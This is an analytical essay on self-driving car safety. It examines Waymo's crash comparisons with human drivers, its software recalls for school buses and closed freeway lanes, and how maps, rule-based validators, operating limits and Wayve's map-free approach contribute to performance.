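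Some of the remaining crashes must be caused by inattention from the driver behind. Others may happen because a driverless car stopped where nobody expected it to, since these cars often stop when a scene is confusing. Neither set of figures separates the two causes, so this category may include some crashes that happened because a car misread a scene.

### How the human benchmark works

The human benchmark is an estimate that depends on several choices. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, and only on surface streets because its freeway mileage is still too small to compare. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which raises the human rate because people crash more often in dense districts.

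Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and correcting for this raises the human rate for any-injury crashes by nearly half. Without the correction, the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag crashes have no such correction, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, the same rate as a driverless car that hits a human-driven one after 100 miles. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they do when crashed vehicles are counted.

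Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including one from 2025 that compares crash rates by type over the first 56.7 million miles. The method still involves judgment. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area, without reweighting or correcting for unreported crashes.

Their study is therefore a useful check, since it handles the reporting problem differently. They started with 977 incidents involving several companies between 2021 and 2024 and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, answering yes or maybe for only 22 percent. This judgment is subjective, but police were in fact involved in 68 percent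 of the crashes they marked yes and 16 percent of those they marked no.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. In San Francisco, the reduction for all crashes was smaller, at 35 percent. The study is a preprint and still relies on Waymo's mileage data, but it is good evidence that Waymo's choice of benchmark did not create the overall advantage.

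The sorting also explains why raw totals are misleading. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes in six months of federal records. Many crashes in such records are trivial, and in 41 percent of Waymo's crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Critics cited by Infobae object to using the average driver as the benchmark, because the average includes old cars and distracted people. They think the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites insurance research that Swiss Re did with the company, comparing its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so the age of the average car explains little of the gap. Emergency braking also does not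 easily explain a 96 percent reduction at intersections, where Waymo says such systems do not yet help much.

Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to exclude, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A fleet's advantage over a sober, attentive driver could therefore be much smaller than its advantage over the average driver. Empty cars also reduce injuries, and Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside about half of the driverless Waymo cars that crashed. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, so empty cars are not the main explanation for the lower injury rate.

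### Deaths and short records

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. According to *Data*, a local news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off.

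The figures from Teoh and colleagues show how little a few fatal crashes can establish about whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. In the cities and years they studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were in a fatal crash on surface streets. A fleet as safe as these drivers would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, on average. It would have one or none about 2 percent of the time, and two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. One more motorcyclist running into a stopped car could therefore change whether the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, regardless of what the software did.

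Waymo has tried to compensate for the shortage of data by reconstructing real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because many drivers who started a crash could have avoided it by staying sober and within the speed limit.

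Tesla's record is much shorter. Over its 380,000 unsupervised miles, a fleet only as safe as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have a 24 percent chance of no injury crashes, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 78 percent chance. If "notable" covers every injury, Tesla's claim of no notable incidents slightly favors Waymo's level of safety over the human level. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it beats the human rate, and about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious injuries.

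Waymo's early results in Austin show how quickly a crash rate based on few miles can change. In the IIHS study, its crash rate there was slightly higher than the human rate, but according to Collision Repair Mag, this was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. One crash fewer would have made the rate about half the human rate, and one more would have made it about 1.5 times the human rate. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

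Federal crash reports do not show how often Teslas crash per mile driven. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles in enough detail to calculate rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had parts blacked out, and some companies withheld entire descriptions.

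### The Santa Monica collision

Statistics of this kind cannot show whether a particular crash was avoidable. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away with no one inside. It hit a nine-year-old who was crossing in the middle of a block, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators. The child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records.

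Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says, as quoted in NTD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

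The 14 mph figure comes from a model of human driving. For such judgments, Waymo imagines a driver who is sober and already looking toward the danger, then estimates when this driver would react and how fast the car would still be going on impact. If the driver and the software brake equally hard, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, hitting at 6 mph instead of 14 mph requires braking about a quarter of a second sooner. This matters because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

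But Waymo's comparison appears to start the human driver at the same 17 mph. Under the same braking assumption, a driver going 12 mph with any realistic reaction time would have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A person who saw all this might have slowed down before the child appeared, as Koopman did for the dog on the leash. Seventeen mph may have been a reasonable speed on that street, but the model measures only how well the software reacted, not whether it should have expected a child.

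### What crash rates leave out

Most misread scenes never lead to a collision. Suppose Waymo's fleet misread one more scene every 100,000 miles, and one in a thousand of those mistakes injured somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 2,700 mistakes and about three injury crashes, raising Waymo's total from 183 to 186. Its reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82 percent. Driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane usually causes no collision because nobody is in the way.

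In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones. Federal data included no crash involving freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have left out such a crash anyway.

The comparison also leaves out collisions in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo car stopped in an odd place and two other drivers collided while steering around it, their crash would not appear. All the miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. The comparison excludes the cities Waymo entered most recently, where its software has the least local experience.

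Koopman told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo responds to such doubts by arguing that its fleet is large enough to regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled such situations badly. This argument is strong for hazards that cause injuries when a driver makes a mistake, but weak for unfamiliar scenes, because a car that stopped whenever it was confused could have few serious crashes and still understand very little of what it saw.

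## Whether a repair for one failure carries over to similar cases

Unlike a crash rate, a recall identifies a particular mistake, what the company changed, and when. Waymo's recalls can therefore serve as a rough natural experiment in whether each repair fixed only one mistake or also prevented related ones.

A software recall rarely takes a car off the road. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and Waymo often files its report after sending new software to the whole fleet. The number of cars in each recall mostly reflects the size of that fleet. The table draws on Waymo's reports to NHTSA and, for November 2026, on press accounts of them.

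| Filed | Cars | What happened | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow | Software |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times | Software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Software |
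| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into a flooded road | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Software, better warning of planned closures, more remote help |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after an officer had stopped it | Software |

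The reports rarely make clear whether engineers trained a network on new examples or wrote a rule, and often the only clue is the wording of the remedy. The difference matters because a rule about school buses is unlikely to change how a car treats a fire truck, whereas a network trained on more buses might also treat fire trucks better.

### Three early repairs

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both cars made the same mistake in almost the same scene, which suggests a gap in what they had learned rather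 than a random lapse.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the Waymo car that hit a utility pole had detected it but given it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how bad a collision with it would be. The map also lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole. Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, so that repair applies to more than utility poles. It also added road edges to the map, but these protect a car only where they have been drawn.

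Waymo's vehicles also collided with chains and gates. NHTSA cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. New software reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The report, dated more than four months after the update, lists no later collisions, though Waymo may have counted only those under the old software.

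None of these three problems led to a later recall in the table, so the repairs may well have fixed them. It is harder to tell whether the repairs helped with anything else. The case most similar to a chain across a driveway is probably a row of cones across a lane, since both mean that the road beyond is closed. But a car that has only learned to avoid hitting barriers can still drive between two cones without touching either.

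### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver ends the signal. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new software could classify a stopped car as blocking the school bus, and the car would then drive past the stop arm to make room.

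The first case Waymo traces to this fault occurred on September 22. A media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta that day led NHTSA to open an inquiry in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month, and the company updated all its cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin had meanwhile documented 19 illegal school bus passings. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would do so. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall that December. He said the company was proud of its safety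 record, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

In the cases Waymo describes, the cars detected the school bus and stopped or began to stop for it, so the failure was in interpreting why the bus was standing there, not in perception or memory. A person knows that a bus with its stop arm out is letting children on or off, and that a car waiting behind it is not holding it up. Waymo's remedy seems to be a rule that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. Such a rule could correct the behavior without enabling the car to recognize what the bus is doing.

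Koopman's calculation left out the effect of one change on other kinds of situation, and this fault shows that the effect can be harmful. A change to a shared part of the software, presumably meant to improve prediction everywhere, broke a behavior that had been working. When many situations depend on the same part of the software, changing it can spread mistakes as well as improvements.

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the software update. NTSB is investigating a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, and others like it, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. On November 6, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The agency's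 reason was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

A majority of incidents after the remedy date doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the one before it. Waymo's first known case came 56 days before the end of the update, and the query opened 354 days after it. Even without the summer vacation, the later period is about five times as long. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same daily rate, about five-sixths of the incidents would have come after the remedy date, and more if the fleet was growing. If 60 percent came after that date, the daily rate would have fallen by about 70 percent, but if 90 percent did, the rate would not have improved. These estimates assume that NHTSA started counting at the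 first known case.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair. At least one did so after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, which a rule about priorities could not prevent. If most of the later passings had other causes of this kind, the repair may have fixed the fault it targeted without preventing other faults that lead to the same mistake. If the cars were still trying to get out of the bus's way, the repair did not fix that fault either. The November update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so Waymo had tried to fix more than the one fault.

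### Closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the neighboring lane and into active construction. One passenger recalled that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026).

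Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. In Phoenix, the cars failed at perception because they didn't recognize the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the failure may have been partly one of understanding, if a car recognized the construction zone but treated another hazard as worse.

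The June repair was broader than the one for school buses. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to the freeways on June 25.

The next cases to appear in a recall were eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers's (2026) account of Waymo's filing in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Another car tried to get around a highway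 patrol car that was holding back traffic, a maneuver called a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide and filed a new recall on November 19. It had not finished the remedy when Rivers wrote on November 30. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the fleet is back to driving mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

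Thirteen cars entered closed areas in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the filing lists 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. That is a poor result for a repair meant to help cars recognize such places. The comparison is rough, because Waymo does not publish how far its cars drove on freeways in either period, and the November recall covers closed lanes in general, not just construction zones. Waymo attributes the later incidents to "unusual circumstances" and reports no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

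Of all Waymo's recalls, this one gives the best public evidence that repairs were narrow, fixing one kind of case without fixing similar ones. In April the cars missed ramp signs, in May they drove between cones, and by the fall they were entering closed lanes again, after engineers had worked on both recognition and priorities. A human driver doesn't need a separate lesson for each case, because the signs and cones serve the same purpose. The rolling roadblock also serves that purpose, but the only cue is a patrol car driving oddly. A driver who understood that the police wanted everyone to stay back would not try to pass on the shoulder.

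The Waymo case is weaker evidence about what a neural network can learn. Waymo has not said how much of the June software came from new training and how much from rules, so the failures may reflect the limits of its rules. The public accounts also don't describe the October scenes in enough detail to tell whether they were new variants or close repeats of those in May.

Waymo had also responded to a flood by restricting where its cars could drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from roads and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, the company said it was still developing a final remedy. Such a restriction protects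 people immediately, but while it lasts nobody can observe whether the cars have learned anything general about water.

### An officer hidden by traffic

On May 8, 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a retelling of the recall filing by the car-news site AutoSpies.

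Waymo had probably described the same crash to NHTSA in May, in a report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The exact date and street names are blacked out, but the month and sequence of events match. A Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded". An officer directed a car on the cross street to enter, and the two collided, with the Waymo car moving at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt, but both cars needed towing. The report omits that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, so a reader would have taken the crash for a misjudged gap in traffic rather than the failure of memory revealed only in the recall filing.

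The car saw the officer and obeyed the signal, but it apparently treated the order as over once it lost sight of the officer. Remembering that the officer was still standing behind the traffic would not have been enough. The car also had to know that an order to stop lasts until the officer or a colleague changes it, a rule about authority that it could not observe in the scene.

A general repair would help in other cases where something hides a signal, such as a crossing guard behind a bus or a road worker's stop sign behind a truck. A rule that kept the car waiting for a set time after an officer disappeared wouldn't help in those cases. Waymo's cars must already handle trucks that hide a red light, but they can keep checking for the light because its position is on the map, which can't show where an officer will stand.

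Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It had begun sending out the school bus repair about six weeks after the first known case. The longer wait might mean the problem was harder to solve, or that Waymo considered it less urgent. No later failure of this kind had become public by the end of November, but three weeks is too short to judge the repair.

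### Repairs that leave no news

A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company expands into more complex environments. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes a recall as proof of danger. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, and its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school-bus recall. But the reply doesn't settle whether the repairs generalize, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers even if each repair works only in situations close to the original failure.

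A better defense is that the public rarely hears about successful repairs. If Waymo repaired 100 faults in a year, and 90 of the repairs held and also prevented related mistakes, the public would hear only about the ten that failed. Waymo was already working on chains and gates when NHTSA began asking about them, and it presumably fixes many faults in routine updates that never lead to a recall. If the June software also kept cars out of closed city streets, the incidents it prevented would not appear in any report.

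Of the five software repairs in place by the summer of 2026, the ones for school buses and construction zones were followed by further federal action over the same kind of mistake. The ones for the towed pickup, the pole and the chains were not, but this does not establish that they hold, because some repairs are tested less often than others. A Waymo car may not meet another pickup towed at that angle for years, so that repair could be useless and nobody would know, whereas school buses stop every school day. The public record is most informative about the situations that recur most often, and there it is unfavorable to Waymo.

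It also shows that a shortage of examples can't be the whole problem. A fleet of thousands of cars encounters many stopped school buses and lane closures, and it probably handles most of them correctly. The remaining failures may come from unusual combinations within these ordinary situations, like Koopman's loose stop sign.

Outsiders could judge the repairs if they knew how many times Waymo's cars met a school bus with its stop arm out before and after the update, how many times they passed it, and why. Waymo presumably has these figures. NHTSA sent the company a formal request for information during its first school-bus inquiry (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025) and could ask for the counts in the new inquiry.

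## How much maps, written rules and operating limits contribute

Some of Waymo's fixes, such as adding road edges to a map and barring cars from roads likely to flood, involved no training. Maps, written rules and operating limits also support the cars on ordinary trips, so some of what looks like learned skill may come from them.

### What the map holds

A high-definition map is a three-dimensional record of the permanent parts of a street, usually accurate to about ten centimeters. It gives each lane's edges, center line, and direction of travel, and the lanes a car can reach from it. It also includes curbs, stop lines, crosswalks, speed limits, and the position of each traffic light along with the lanes it controls.

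To use the map, a car must know its own position to within a fraction of a lane's width. Satellite positioning is too crude for this among tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) found in *Dash2Sim*, a study of dashcam videos, that GPS routinely placed the car in an adjacent city block. A robotaxi therefore starts from a rough estimate and compares its lidar readings of curbs, poles and buildings with the same surfaces in the map. It adjusts the estimate with small shifts and rotations until the two line up, and relies on wheel and motion sensors between matches.

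The car can use its map to look up what lies ahead. At a complicated junction, it uses the map to locate its own traffic light in the camera image, so it only has to recognize the color. The map also gives the location of a stop sign behind a tree before any sensor can detect it. Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning information the car has before it senses its surroundings. The company says the map helps most in poor visibility and on complex roads.

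A map can also help with some rare objects. If the map shows a flat road and the lidar detects something four feet high on it, the car can tell that there is an obstacle even if no network recognizes it. That would be enough reason to brake for Marcus's overturned trailer.

### Cones across a mapped lane

The map becomes misleading when the street changes. Suppose a road crew closes a lane with a diagonal row of cones and sends traffic across the double yellow line. The map still shows the closed lane as open and the lane drivers should now use as carrying oncoming traffic. The car has to detect the cones, treat them as a single boundary, and follow that boundary instead of the map. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously, which helps later cars but not the first one to arrive.

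Ghosh and colleagues tested planning software on such scenes by turning dashcam videos into simulations of 2,201 work zones in 17 American cities. Five planners drove through each simulation for 15 seconds. Every planner received the correct positions of all objects and a map of the permanent lanes, so none could fail because it had not detected a cone. The learned planners had trained on a million examples from an ordinary driving data set, but on none of the work zones. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, progress, comfort and staying within the permitted lanes.

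| Planner | Method | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto | Learned, with a rule-based safety mechanism | 57.5 | 4.7% |

Comparing the two versions of Pluto comes closest to isolating the effect of written rules, which raised the score by about 25 points and more than halved the collision rate. But rules did not give PDM-Closed the ability to change lanes, which many work zones require, so it often made little progress even though it hardly ever hit anything.

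The map also seems to have misled some planners. For the scores in the table, a planner could use only the lanes that the human driver in the video used. When Ghosh and colleagues allowed any mapped lane, the score of the better version of Pluto rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and the share of scenes in which it strayed outside the permitted area fell from 17.8 to 1.2 percent. Most of its violations were therefore in mapped lanes that the human driver avoided. The researchers suspect that Pluto relies on the center lines it receives as input, which help in normal traffic but mislead it when cones mark a different path.

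Training PlanTF on work zones from a single city improved its performance across all 17 cities, and training on ten cities gave it most of the available gain. Even then, it only matched the untrained Diffusion Planner's low score. The simulated traffic was simple, and Ghosh and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether these scores predict performance on real roads.

### Checks on a proposed path

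Written rules can also filter out unsafe paths. Engineers call a program that does this, such as Waymo's safety layer, a validator. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, with their Mobileye colleague Shaked Shammah, published one set of limits for a validator, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its formulas express principles of careful driving, such as leaving room for the car ahead, not cutting in recklessly, and being cautious where the view is blocked.

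The formula for following another car assumes a bad but plausible case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time, and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car at a rate of at most b_max. If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

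If both cars travel at 20 meters per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 meters per second squared, the required gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 meters. The validator would reject a planned path that closes the gap to 30 meters. The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 meters per second squared, it would need only about 14 meters.

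This is close to the abstract rule that Marcus wants, "don't run into big things", and it needs no training examples. For an overturned trailer, which isn't moving, v_f is zero and the formula gives a required distance of 68 meters. But the perception software still has to detect the object, and rare cases can violate the formula's assumptions. For example, a car ahead that hits a wall stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

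A validator can also reject the correct path. A rule against entering an oncoming lane is sound almost everywhere, but it blocks the only legal way through some work zones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the simulator's scoring penalizes even recordings of good human driving for this reason. Rejecting a path also does not produce a better one, so if the planner has no acceptable path, the vehicle usually stops.

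Waymo tries to make its learned model easier to check. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange learned vectors, which carry a lot of information but cannot be read by people. The model also produces a compact description of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which the validation layer can compare each path with.

The layer that checks Waymo's planned paths is less independent of the main model than a separate set of written rules would be. It enforces hard limits, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, and it uses some signals from the main model, so the two may share weaknesses. Neither of Waymo's two posts about its AI reports how often the layer rejects a path, which would be the most direct measure of its contribution.

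### Keeping cars away from hard situations

An operating limit keeps a car out of some rare situations without changing its software. Suppose a fleet meets ten such situations per million miles, six of them in snow, where it drives 4 percent of its miles. If the company parks the cars when it snows, the rate falls by more than half, to about 4.2 per million.

How much an operating limit reduces service depends on where the company operates. Parking the cars when it snows takes away almost no service in Phoenix but a good deal in Denver. Waymo's Denver service uses a vehicle and a driving system that the company designed with snowier roads in mind, according to Quartz (2026). A company can also set a limit after a failure, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways in November 2026.

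Neighborhood limits similarly let a company open the streets it has mapped and tested and leave the rest for later. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles, a little more than the area of Chicago, to its territory in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A company could not cover that much by fixing each new street's problems one at a time, although the preparation may have taken months.

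Limits work best for conditions that a dispatcher can know in advance, such as forecast snow or the location of a freeway. But a crew may put out cones an hour before the car arrives, and a street can flood within minutes. The car then has to recognize for itself that it has reached the edge of its operational design domain and stop somewhere safe. The San Antonio car detected the water and drove in anyway, so a limit on deep water would not have helped unless the car had also judged the water better.

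### Moving to new places without a detailed map

If a car can drive well without a detailed map of the area, its skill there cannot come from such a map. Wayve says its software depends on neither high-definition maps nor hand-coded rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026). The company has also published figures on how much local data its software needs for a new country.

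Wayve took a model trained in Britain to the United States, where cars drive on the right. It did poorly at first, but improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving and fortyfold after another 400 hours, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Collecting the 500 hours took eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result as "approaching UK-equivalent performance". The same magazine account reports that 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle brought an eightfold improvement.

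Wayve measured these results itself, and the accounts do not define the measure. If both American figures are relative to the first drives, then five times as much data made the model eight times better. So steep a gain suggests the model was learning common local conventions, such as four-way stops and right turns on red. At 25 mph, 500 hours of driving covers 12,500 miles. At Koopman's illustrative rate of one surprise per million miles, that data would probably contain none. The local data could hardly have prepared the model for rare American situations, so any ability to handle them must have come from its earlier training.

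Wayve then tested the model in Germany without any German training, and it did three times better than on its first American drives. The company attributes this to each country making the next one easier. That may be true, but the model had also just learned to drive on the right, as Germans do.

This objection applies less to Japan, where people drive on the left. Wayve's cars drove there without maps on the first day, and their performance doubled within a month on the company's own measure, according to UKTN (2025). Japanese data made up 1 percent of the training data at that point and 2 percent after three months, according to EVMagz. Wayve reports that the later model improved by 275 percent in Japan and by 150 to 210 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States. Shared driving skills could explain the gains in all four countries, but so could other changes to the model.

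Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the broadest test, a tour of 90 cities in 90 days with one unmodified model. Wayve had no earlier data for 14 percent of the cities, or about 13, and only sparse data from partners for another 47 percent. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invests in Wayve, says the total later passed 500 cities. But a person supervised every drive, and the post gives no takeover rate, so the cars could have completed the tour even if they needed help every few miles.

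Wayve's taxi service in London opened in September 2026 with a supervisor in every car. During a demonstration two days earlier, the supervisor briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben, and the company could not say when the service would run without supervisors, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. London is Wayve's home city, so a lack of local data is unlikely to be why the cars still have supervisors. The software transfers well for a supervised system, but Wayve has not yet shown that it is reliable enough to drive alone anywhere.

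Tesla's supervised software also works on streets across the United States without a prior lane-by-lane survey. According to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), Tesla's driverless rides are available in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, often in only a small part of the city. Both companies that play down detailed maps therefore still rely on supervisors or operating limits.

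### How long Waymo takes to open a city

Waymo enters a city in stages. People first drive the cars by hand, and then the software drives with a specialist at the wheel, according to The Robot Report. Next, employees ride with nobody at the wheel. Waymo was about to start this stage in four cities in July 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026). Waymo then gradually invites members of the public before it opens the service to everyone.

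San Diego and Tampa are poor evidence that Waymo is speeding up, because the difference between them depends on when the San Diego count starts. Compton reports San Diego's first public riders in September 2026, and Tampa's first riders came on the same day, about nine months after Waymo announced in late November 2025 that it was preparing for Tampa. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025* (2025) reports that Waymo began visiting San Diego in January 2025, 19 months before the first public riders, but that visit began as a test trip. SanDiegoVille (2025) reported plans for an actual service there in November 2025, and counting from then gives about ten months.

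In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo credits a "generalizable Driver" and a standard procedure for making driverless launches routine. Opening several cities at once suggests that little of the software is specific to any one of them. The nine or ten months of preparation also include mapping, safety validation, permits and depots. Waymo has not published how many hours of local driving it used for training, so its transfer to new cities can't be compared with Wayve's, which used 500 hours.

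### A crutch or local knowledge

Critics see maps as a crutch, because a car that looks up its lane has not shown that it can find one itself, and its success in fifteen mapped cities is weak evidence of how it would do in an unmapped one. Detailed maps are also expensive infrastructure, which is why Sequoia Capital, a technology investor, counts driving without them among Wayve's advantages.

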